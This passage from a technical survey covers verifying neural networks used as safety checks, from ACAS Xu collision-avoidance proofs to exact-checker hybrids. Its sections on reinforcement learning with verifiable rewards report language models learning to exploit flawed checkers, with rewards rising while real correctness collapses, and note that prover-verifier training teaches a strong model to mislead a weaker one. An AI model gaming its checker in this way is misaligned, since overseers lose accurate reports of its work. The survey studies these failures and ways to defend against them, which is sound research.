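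### Ten properties and an exact solver

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements about every input in a region, not just the simulated ones. Their solver looks for an input that breaks the stated property, much as a SAT solver looks for a violation in a safety check.

Verifying these networks is difficult because each has 300 hidden units, called ReLUs, that output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which units output zero, the remaining problem is linear and the standard simplex method can solve it, but there are 2^300 possible combinations. Reluplex lets a candidate solution break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits into cases only when a unit keeps violating the rule. The problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time remains exponential.

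Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| 3, 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the network never answers "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
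| 5, 6, 9, 10. Advice is consistent within a given region | Proved, one network each |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never orders a strong turn | Timed out, one network |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the network answers "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated, one network |

Katz and colleagues decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory. For property 8, they found a real copying error, an input on which the network and the table disagree. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

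Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee that its proofs are sound. Verification tools have become much faster since then. Reluplex took about 110 hours to check Property 1 alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the same networks and properties but allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks.

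A more basic limitation is that each property concerns a single advisory. The network may satisfy property 3 by always ordering a turn when an intruder is dead ahead, but still order the turn too late. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks.

### Following whole encounters

To prove that aircraft stay apart, an analysis has to include how they move after each advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for two simplified systems of their own, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. They computed a table for each system and trained networks on it.

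One method divides the possible encounters into small cells and uses a verification tool to find every advisory that a network might give anywhere in each cell. For each advisory, it computes which cells the encounter could reach one second later. It repeats this until a near mid-air collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing. The method overestimates what can happen, so a "safe" result is sound, but a failed proof may be a false alarm.

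Both systems passed verification under narrow conditions. VerticalCAS was safe against an intruder in level flight as long as the pilot's acceleration stayed within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value. The proof failed with a three-second pilot delay because the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot acted on outdated instructions. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

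The proof for HorizontalCAS needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, with the aircraft speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. With even slight uncertainty about the turn rates, the proof failed until Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks on a more cautious table. They could not prove safety with 5% errors in measured position, or when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

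### Collisions in the original networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, returned to the original 45 networks and covered their full range of speeds. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

They worked backwards from the collision:

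1. Round the networks' inputs to a grid, so that each network has only a finite number of cases to answer.
2. Divide all the near mid-air collisions, here a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million groups.
3. For each group, compute every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier, and keep those in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
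4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which means the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In that case a complete path to a collision exists.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding. The aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

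In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone. The network issues a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get clear. In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving out of its path, and the network turns the drone back into that path. In a third, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone and the bearing input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

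They did prove, in 32 minutes, that the version with rounded inputs is safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a case where the original networks allowed a collision.

Random testing would easily have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of two situations. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when they were converging vertically, so most batches in the second situation contained none. The simulated collisions at equal height also came from a narrow range of speeds. The fastest drone in any of them flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882.

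### Why agreement with the table was not enough

An agreement rate of 98% weights every state equally, and most states are easy. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, but only 15% are when they are less than 5,000 feet apart. The networks trained in that study became less accurate as the distance shrank. Julian and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, since their network disagreed with the table in 2% of all states but in 6–10% of those where the table's advisory is a turn.

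An encounter is also a long sequence of decisions. The one with the late flip lasted 159 seconds. If a network had an independent 2% chance of departing from the table at each second, it would match the table throughout such an encounter only about 4% of the time. This figure is rough because real errors cluster. Many departures are harmless, but each one moves the drone into a state it would not have reached under the table.

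The table may also have contributed to the collisions. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table, so the collisions they found do not prove that compression made the system worse. In the encounter with the slow drone, the network commanded a turn as early as it could, and a perfect copy of the table might have done no better.

A network with a lower agreement rate can also be safe, because safety depends on where the network disagrees with its table. The VerticalCAS networks matched their table only 94.9% of the time, but Julian and Kochenderfer still proved them safe within the stated limits.

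### Keeping the part of the table that the network gets wrong

Damour and colleagues used the table as the specification and built a hybrid that uses a network only where they could prove that it matches the table. They divided the states into boxes with table entries at the corners. A box passes if the table allows every advisory the network can give anywhere inside it. A fast approximate tool settled many boxes in about 15 minutes per network, and exact solvers spent another 48 to 63 hours on the rest. The hybrid stores the table's entries for every box that failed. In flight, a simple program uses the stored entries for the current box if there are any, and the network otherwise.

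A badly trained network would make this stored extract longer, but it could not make the hybrid disagree with the table. According to Christensen and colleagues, the two networks in the best configurations agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The proofs cover only a small part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes, less than 1% of those needed for all speeds. They argue that these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", but that is not a proof for the other speeds. The collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations mostly involved a slow drone and a fast intruder.

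Christensen and colleagues applied the idea to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored all the exceptions.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The hybrid matches the table at every grid point, and in flight it rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point. Unlike Damour and colleagues' boxes, this match does not cover the network's behaviour between grid points, but the system never runs the network there.

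The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS Xu table requires, although their prototypes are far smaller than the full system. The hybrids also keep only the best advisory for each state and discard the scores, which ACAS Xu uses to handle several intruders at once. A plain list of best advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS. Both lists would be smaller than the hybrids as built and would need no network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid to 20 MiB, but the list could be packed more tightly too.

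Networks may compress the tables better at full scale. Christensen and colleagues expect each part of ACAS Xu to have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in their prototype. They also expect a full-scale hybrid to be considerably larger, and they have not yet built one.

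## What happens when something searches for the learned check's errors

A test-set error rate is a reliable guide only if cases are chosen independently of the check. Real designs often aren't, because engineers use computers to try thousands of variants and keep the cheaper or faster ones that still pass. Such a search can find the check's errors without anyone intending it. If a train spends less time in stations when its doors unlock slightly early, a search for shorter stops will repeatedly try early unlocking and keep any version that passes.

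### How selection multiplies a small error rate

Suppose a surrogate passes 1% of unsafe designs and 95% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 candidates as the share of unsafe ones varies.

| Unsafe candidates | Unsafe designs passed | Safe designs passed | Share of passed designs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9,405 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 4,750 | about 1 in 100 |
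| 99% | 99 | 95 | about 51% |

The surrogate is the same in every row, and its false-safe rate is always 1%. In terms of odds,

odds that a passed design is unsafe = odds that a candidate is unsafe × (0.01 / 0.95).

The surrogate therefore divides the odds by 95. That is plenty when they start at 1 to 99, but if the search has raised them to 99 to 1, the surrogate only lowers them to about even.

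If the false-safe rate stayed at 1%, an engineer could allow for this by estimating how many candidates are unsafe. But a search that learns from the verdicts can also raise the false-safe rate. The simplest way is to keep trying small variations of an unsafe design. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the search has a 50% chance of getting one through within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within about 300. A search that also learns which changes bring a design closer to passing will need fewer attempts. If such a search raised the pass rate of unsafe designs to 50%, and 99% of candidates were unsafe, 98% of the designs that passed would be unsafe.

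Retrying is useless against a sound verifier, because an unsafe design has no chance of passing on any attempt.

Engineers already know this problem from using learned models to optimise designs for performance. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) warns that the search drifts towards invalid designs whose performance the model overestimates. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still treats this as the main difficulty, because the best designs often lie where training data are sparse. Both papers are about predicted performance rather than safety verdicts, but a search can exploit errors in either.

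### Small changes to formulas with known answers

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far a search can raise NeuroSAT's error rate. Running an exact solver on every altered formula would have been slow, so they allowed only changes that cannot affect the answer:

- In a satisfiable formula, the search may add or remove literals as long as every clause keeps one literal that a known satisfying assignment makes true.
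- In an unsatisfiable formula, it may delete literals, which only makes the clauses harder to satisfy, as long as no clause becomes empty.
- It may also add clauses to an unsatisfiable formula, since this can't remove the contradiction.

The faulty train door illustrates the first rule. Its formula holds when m, l and o are all true. Removing "not m" from (not m or l) leaves (l), which is still true for those values, so the door is still unsafe and confirming this doesn't require a solver.

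Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and it classified 89% of ordinary test formulas correctly. They then used the network's own weights to search for changes to the formulas that would cause errors. Altering at most 5% of the literals brought accuracy on satisfiable formulas below 20%. Since satisfiable means unsafe, the false-safe rate was above 80%, compared with the 27% that Selsam and colleagues measured on unaltered 40-variable formulas. Altering just 0.2% of the literals, or about two in a formula with a thousand, made the network miss more than half of the unsafe formulas.

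Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. An engineer who tested the surrogate with random design changes would wrongly conclude that small changes don't matter.

The search caused errors less often on unsatisfiable formulas, where deleting literals produced a false alarm in about 30% of cases. This may be because NeuroSAT tends to answer SAT only after it has found a solution, and an unsatisfiable formula has none.

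Geisler and colleagues then trained the network for ten more rounds on data that included altered formulas. For comparison, they trained another network on 10% more ordinary data. The table gives overall accuracy.

| Test formulas | Ordinary training | More ordinary data | Retrained on altered formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unaltered | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, altered by the search | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
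| 50–100 variables, unaltered | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, altered by the search | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| SATLIB, an outside benchmark | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

Retraining helped a little, though more than adding ordinary data did. But half of the generated formulas are satisfiable, so 54% accuracy is barely better than guessing. The researchers also had to use milder changes in training than in testing, because training on severe ones made the network worse. The drop on SATLIB is within the variation between training runs.

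The search needed access to the network's weights. An outside attacker may not have that access, but a design tool often does, because methods that optimise against a learned model commonly use its gradient.

In image recognition, making a network more robust often makes it less accurate. Geisler and colleagues prove that SAT has no such trade-off, because every altered formula has a definite right answer, which a perfect solver would find. They suspect that NeuroSAT either learned an easier problem from its training data, as Yehuda and colleagues' theorem suggests, or is not expressive enough to learn the real one.

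### Language models trained against imperfect checkers

Much more evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker accepts or rejects each, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. Training therefore uses every verdict to search for answers that pass. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a false "safe" verdict.

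*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checkers. On one mathematics benchmark, a checker that compared answers using fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on the same benchmark. Another learned checker accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

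Those figures are for ordinary answers. On inputs that researchers chose to mislead the checker, three models that are now old had average false acceptance rates of 80.6% (Llama-3-70B), 14.6% (GPT-4o) and 6.0% (o1).

The effect on training depends mainly on whether the model can find an error and repeat it. If errors are random, they shrink the training signal by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

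For the surrogate in the calculation above, J is 1 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.94, so random errors at those rates would do little harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the verdicts on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, researchers planted an error that the model could learn to trigger, and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a planted error worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

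### Rewards that rise while answers get worse

A more accurate learned checker can be easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took a small language model that judged mathematical answers and trained it further on labelled verdicts. Among answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, the model then accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

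They then trained another model using each version of the learned checker as a second check after the rule-based one. With the original version, the trained model averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. With the improved version, rewards matched the scores of an independent judge, GPT-4o, for about 450 rounds. Then the rewards jumped, the judge's scores fell steeply, and training collapsed. The best average before the collapse was 55.6%. GPT-4o is also a learned checker, although its scores closely matched people's judgments on ordinary answers.

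The original version may have been lucky. When Huang and colleagues tested it directly, it also accepted over 20% of the wrong answers in several adversarial categories. They suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find those errors, in which case a stronger one might. A different learned checker, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, did much better, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the judge's scores throughout training.

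In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain decisions made by software access rules. The rules covered only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision. That program, rather than a learned judge, scored every explanation, even when a different checker supplied the reward.

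Training with the exact score as the reward raised the average score on new rules from 0.731 to 0.871. When the reward came from a checker that measured only part of what makes an explanation good, the checker's score was 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. All ten replication runs showed some damage, and in seven it was clearly larger than chance would explain, but its size varied. The harmful checker was an ordinary program, so exploitable checks are not limited to neural networks. A language model used as the checker did no harm in this test.

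False acceptances can also become more common as training goes on. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the criteria that a checker newly credited during training with the verdicts of a panel of stronger models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share that the panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% for a weak checker of medical answers. For a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical answers and between 19% and 28% on science answers. Because these figures are the shares of acceptances that were wrong, they can rise through selection alone. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

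Researchers disagree about how many of these errors come from training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view, that trained models only repeat errors they made before training. In its own experiments, accepted errors spread more when the same error worked across many problems, and this effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. Whether errors increased or decreased also depended on the size of the training steps.

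### When a learned check beats running the tests

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the results of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, and used it to reward models for fixing software bugs. These models' success rate was three percentage points higher than that of models rewarded by running the tests. They credit the network's graded scores, since a pass-or-fail test gives every failed attempt the same score, however close it came.

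The unit tests that the network beat are not a sound verifier, because they are exact only for the inputs they include. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from the same benchmark, an automated search found a patch that passed every test but was known to be wrong.

Shum and colleagues also found that ordinary tests can miss a dangerous checker. Two early versions of their network were almost equally good at picking the best of several solutions, but one led to steady improvement in training and the other to collapse. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse choices when they had more solutions to choose from. With more candidates, a wrong solution is more likely to get an excessively high score and be chosen.

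### Why the checker's own record cannot reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied when accepted errors take over. They assume a checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, and call the share of accepted answers that are wrong q. In their model of training, q grows exactly when

(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0.

Here g, h and n are the directions of change in the network's weights that make right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely. In a simulation, correctness rose along with the reward when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started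 at 30%, and fell from the beginning when q started at 50%.

Another experiment trained a small language model on a task designed to encourage errors, using a checker that examined only part of each answer. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that nobody could have detected this from even the complete record of training, because every answer, verdict and weight would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. An engineer who watches a surrogate's pass rate rise has the same problem. Finding the errors takes information from outside the checker, such as audits of whether particular accepted answers are correct. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were right at the end.

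### Repairs and their limits

Retraining works better on language-model judges than it did on NeuroSAT, but it also leaves some errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining a judge on known errors reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that false acceptances had caused. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

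Researchers can also test a checker before training a model against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this with generated answers and notes that a false-acceptance rate of zero applies only to those cases. Arunkumar and colleagues used a short trial run and two measurements to predict, with some success, which kind of failure a checker would cause. They measured how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high.

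Adding exact checks by a trusted checker during training helps if they are frequent enough. In experiments with planted errors, checking every tenth training step meant that training that would otherwise have stalled permanently was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required checking every second step, and even then the model kept producing the planted error.

An exact checker gives the search less to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a model's most common answer as the training target, but only if Lean accepted a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a search can still exploit a bad translation of the problem into that statement.

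Evidence on defences against exploitable errors is limited. Only seven of the 58 studies tested such a defence during training, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Training a verifier to question a prover

If a learned check will face a search anyway, developers can include one in its training. The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover before accepting a claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train neural networks for both roles. A valid proof system must meet two conditions:

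- Completeness: if the claim is true, the intended prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it faces.

The two error probabilities must add up to less than 1. Unlike a formal verifier's soundness, this kind allows some error, but the limit on that error holds for every false claim and every prover, so searching for a more persuasive argument can't push the error above it. Repetition can make the error very small. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each independent round, its chance of passing 20 rounds is at most about one in a million.

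Asking questions also lets a weak verifier confirm more. A single message from the prover is little more than a certificate, which limits the system to problems in NP. If the prover is powerful enough, many rounds of questions let the system cover everything in PSPACE, including LTL model checking and unsatisfiable formulas that may have no short proof.

Hammond and Adam-Day define the training objectives for such a pair using W₁, the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and W₀, its highest on any false one. The verifier's objective is to minimise W₁ + W₀, and the prover's is to minimise W₁ − W₀. The prover therefore does best by helping the verifier accept true claims and misleading it about false ones. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the two networks form a valid proof system exactly when they reach an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier's strategy is fixed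 first and the prover's is the best response to it. For an earlier game with only one message, they prove that reaching equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. W₁ and W₀ are worst cases, while ordinary training reduces average error against the prover being trained at the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that a language model acting as verifier may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the limit of its competence.

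In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes were identical apart from their labels. It learned to do this almost perfectly by questioning a prover, and the benefit was greatest for verifiers too small to solve the problem alone. The versions with a single message or two provers didn't improve.

The second experiment is closer to practical verification. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, judged whether short Python programs met an English description, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Most also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, a rough measure of worst-case performance.

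Part of that advantage came from a weakness in the training method. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected it, the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate. Neither experiment used the paper's more advanced methods for minimising worst-case error, and the tests included only the trained provers, not every possible prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

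Later designs change the roles. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and trains two others to write up answers, one faithfully and one deceptively. It proves a similar link between equilibrium and soundness, so its soundness also depends on training reaching the equilibrium. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead uses interactive proofs in which the verifier is a fixed algorithm that runs in nearly linear time. Their soundness doesn't depend on training and holds even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

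## Designs that keep an exact check

An ordinary verifier can also be sound regardless of training if an exact program checks either every "safe" verdict or the network that gives it. Searching for the network's mistakes then gains little, because a mistake can't produce a false "safe" verdict. The table lists four designs of this kind and a newer one in which a language model writes the solver.

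| Design | What the engineer has to trust | What a network error costs |
|---|---|---|
| The network guides an exact solver | The solver | Time |
| The network proposes a certificate | The checker | A missing verdict |
| An exact tool re-examines every "safe" verdict | The exact tool | Time or a false alarm |
| An exact tool proves the network itself correct | That tool, and the property it proved | A failed proof, before the network goes into use |
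| A language model writes a solver that outputs proofs | The checker | A missing verdict |

### Guiding an exact solver

Many SAT solvers pick the variable with the highest activity score next. This score rises when the variable takes part in a contradiction, then falls over time. A network can change these scores without affecting soundness.

Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, used NeuroCore, a simplified version of NeuroSAT, to guide a SAT solver. They split formulas from past SAT Competitions and a set of scheduling problems into more than 150,000 subproblems, used the exact solver Z3 to prove each one unsatisfiable, and recorded which variables appeared in the original clauses that each proof used. They trained NeuroCore to predict those variables. Every 100 seconds, a modified MiniSat replaced all its activity scores with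 NeuroCore's predictions.

The modified MiniSat solved 205 of the 400 problems in the 2018 SAT Competition within the time limit, 10% more than the 187 solved by the original. The same change raised the totals from 186 to 206 for the solver Glucose and from 161 to 170 for Z3. MiniSat's gain came almost entirely from satisfiable problems, where its total rose from 109 to 125. Its total for unsatisfiable problems rose only from 78 to 80, although NeuroCore had trained only on unsatisfiable problems. In a safety check, this kind of guidance would mostly help find violations.

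However, the predictions may not have caused the improvement. When Selsam and Bjørner gave Glucose random scores on the same schedule, it solved as many competition problems as with NeuroCore. An earlier version of their paper reported the opposite because of a programming error, which could distort the comparison of speeds but not a verdict. On 303 hard scheduling problems, some of whose subproblems were in the training data, NeuroCore helped Glucose solve 20% more, while random scores made it solve 2.5% fewer. The network had therefore learned something useful about a familiar kind of problem. On the competition's mixture, most of the benefit seems to come from periodically disrupting the search.

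NeuroCore also took a lot of computing power to run, since the experiment used 20 graphics processors. *NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) queries its network only once, before the search begins, which takes 1.7 seconds on average on an ordinary processor. The network predicts a value for each variable, and the solver Kissat tries that value first. Wang and colleagues trained the network on backbone variables, which have the same value in every satisfying assignment, so a wrong first guess for one always leads to backtracking.

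| Competition | Problems tested | Kissat | Kissat with random first values | Kissat with NeuroBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 308 | 193 | 197 | 203 |
| 2023 | 353 | 198 | 190 | 204 |

NeuroBack solved six more problems each year than the better of the two versions without a network. These figures leave out 139 of the 800 competition problems, which were too large for the network's memory limit. On such problems the solver runs as plain Kissat. NeuroBack sped up the search by an average of 53.2% on satisfiable problems and 14.6% on unsatisfiable ones.

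In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues studied the order in which a SAT solver first tries the variables. They made the solver CaDiCaL start with each of 50 randomly chosen variables in turn. On a random formula with 100 variables, the best starting variable made the solver more than 20 times as fast as a typical one did. On a random formula with 250 variables, the gain was only 5.6%, and on four industrial formulas it ranged from 0.8% to 22.5%.

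Their network's benefits faded in the same way. After training on formulas with 20 to 40 variables, it sometimes saved more than half of the solver's propagations on formulas with up to 200 variables, but the savings shrank rapidly on larger ones. On *G4SATBench*'s hard formulas, it saved 10–20% on problems that needed fewer than about 100,000 propagations and made no noticeable difference on the others. A version trained on industrial formulas made no significant difference on formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition.

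Eriksson and colleagues suggest that a long search overwrites the suggested order with the solver's own scores, and that good orders are harder to predict for complex problems. Restoring the suggestion at every restart didn't help, and it slowed the solver down on larger problems. So this kind of guidance helps least on the problems that make people want a surrogate. A bad suggestion can also make the solver time out on a problem it would otherwise have finished.

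### Certificates for both verdicts

A network that writes proofs takes over much more of the solver's work. Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*, built NeuRes, which answers with either a satisfying assignment or a resolution proof. Resolution has only one rule. From (A or x) and (B or not x), where A and B stand for any other literals, it derives (A or B). A formula is UNSAT if a chain of such steps ends in the empty clause. For the train door, three steps are enough:

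1. (m) and (not m or l) give (l).
2. (l) and (not l or not o) give (not o).
3. (not o) and (o) give the empty clause.

NeuRes represents each clause as a vector and scores every pair of clauses. An ordinary program resolves the highest-scoring pair that can be resolved and adds the new clause to the formula. The network then scores the pairs again. At every step, the network also proposes an assignment, which the program tests. A badly trained network could choose useless pairs until it ran out of steps, but it could not produce a false proof.

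Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes on 16,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using certificates from an exact solver, whereas NeuroSAT had needed millions. On formulas with 40 variables, NeuRes proved 99.6% of the unsatisfiable ones and found an assignment for 96.8% of the satisfiable ones. It ran out of steps on the rest. NeuRes solved every formula in the test when it resolved the five best pairs at each step instead of one.

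The researchers also trained a classifier to predict satisfiability from the same network's internal vectors, without a certificate. It labeled 15.7% of the satisfiable formulas UNSAT, compared with a false-safe rate of zero with certificates on the same kind of formula.

NeuRes is still a demonstration, and Ghanem and colleagues say it can't beat industrial solvers. The number of clause pairs it scores grows with the square of the number of clauses. NeuRes may be more useful for shortening proofs. During training, the researchers replaced an exact solver's proof whenever the network found a shorter one, which cut the total length of the training proofs by about 32%.

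### Why "safe" needs the longer certificate

A satisfying assignment certifies SAT with one bit per variable, but a proof of UNSAT can be exponentially long. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes, must be exponentially long. Richer proof formats allow short proofs of this principle, but probably not of every unsatisfiable formula.

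In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem that shows how large the difference can be. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for n = 7,824, where a valid colouring fits in less than a kilobyte, but impossible for n = 7,825, where their proof took up about 200 terabytes.

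In a safety check, a "safe" verdict needs a longer certificate than an "unsafe" one. Even a very capable network needs time to write out a long proof, and checking the proof takes time too. Ghanem and colleagues note that checking a proof in DRAT, a compact format that solvers commonly use, can take longer than finding it.

### A network that serves as the proof

Some properties have a compact certificate that a network can represent directly. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train a small network for one hardware design and one temporal property, then use an exact solver to confirm that the network proves the property. The network trains on random runs of the design, so training requires no verdicts from a model checker.

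Their example is a controller that counts the packets in a buffer. The count climbs from 0 to 7, falls back to 0 and starts again. One requirement is that the buffer fills up again and again, however long the system runs. A violation would be an infinite run in which, after some point, the count never reaches 7.

To rule this out, the certificate assigns every state a positive whole number called its rank, which must fall by at least 1 on every step that starts with the buffer not full. A suitable rank is the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus one. While the buffer fills from 0 to 7, the rank falls from 8 to 1. While it empties, the rank falls from 14 at a count of 6 to 8 at a count of 0, where filling begins again. If the count never reached 7, the rank would have to keep falling forever, which is impossible for a positive whole number. The rank jumps from 1 to 14 just after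 the buffer fills, but the rule doesn't apply to that step because it starts with a full buffer.

For a real design, nobody knows a suitable rank in advance, so the network has to learn one:

1. Simulate the design from random states and collect pairs of consecutive states.
2. Train the network until its ranks obey the rule on every pair.
3. Round the network's weights, so that the exact solver can work with whole numbers.
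4. Ask the solver whether any possible step of the design breaks the rule.
5. If the solver finds such a step, add it to the training data and return to step 2.

If the solver shows that no step breaks the rule, the property holds on every run. The solver only has to consider one step at a time, which is much easier than following whole runs.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared their method with four model checkers on 194 tasks, allowing five hours for each. They made the tasks by varying the parameters of ten hardware designs.

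| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Network as certificate | 180 |
| Commercial tool X | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |
| Commercial tool Y | 0 |

This is the strongest result here for combining a network with an exact check, because the method completed more tasks than established tools while staying sound. The networks had hidden layers of only eight and five neurons. However, the ten designs are common textbook patterns, many of them built around counters, which probably suits a method based on decreasing numbers. On a design without much arithmetic, the network method took a few minutes per task, while the other tools that worked took less than a second. It also failed all ten tasks for another design because training got stuck, though commercial tool X completed them all.

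When training fails, the engineer gets no verdict, because the method can't show that a system is unsafe. On 97% of the tasks, checking with the exact solver also took longer than training.

### Handing doubtful verdicts to the exact tool

If a network outputs only a verdict, an exact tool can recheck every design that the network classifies as safe. A missed violation then wastes only the exact tool's running time, while a false alarm leads someone to investigate or redesign a safe system. The time saved depends on how many designs the network rejects.

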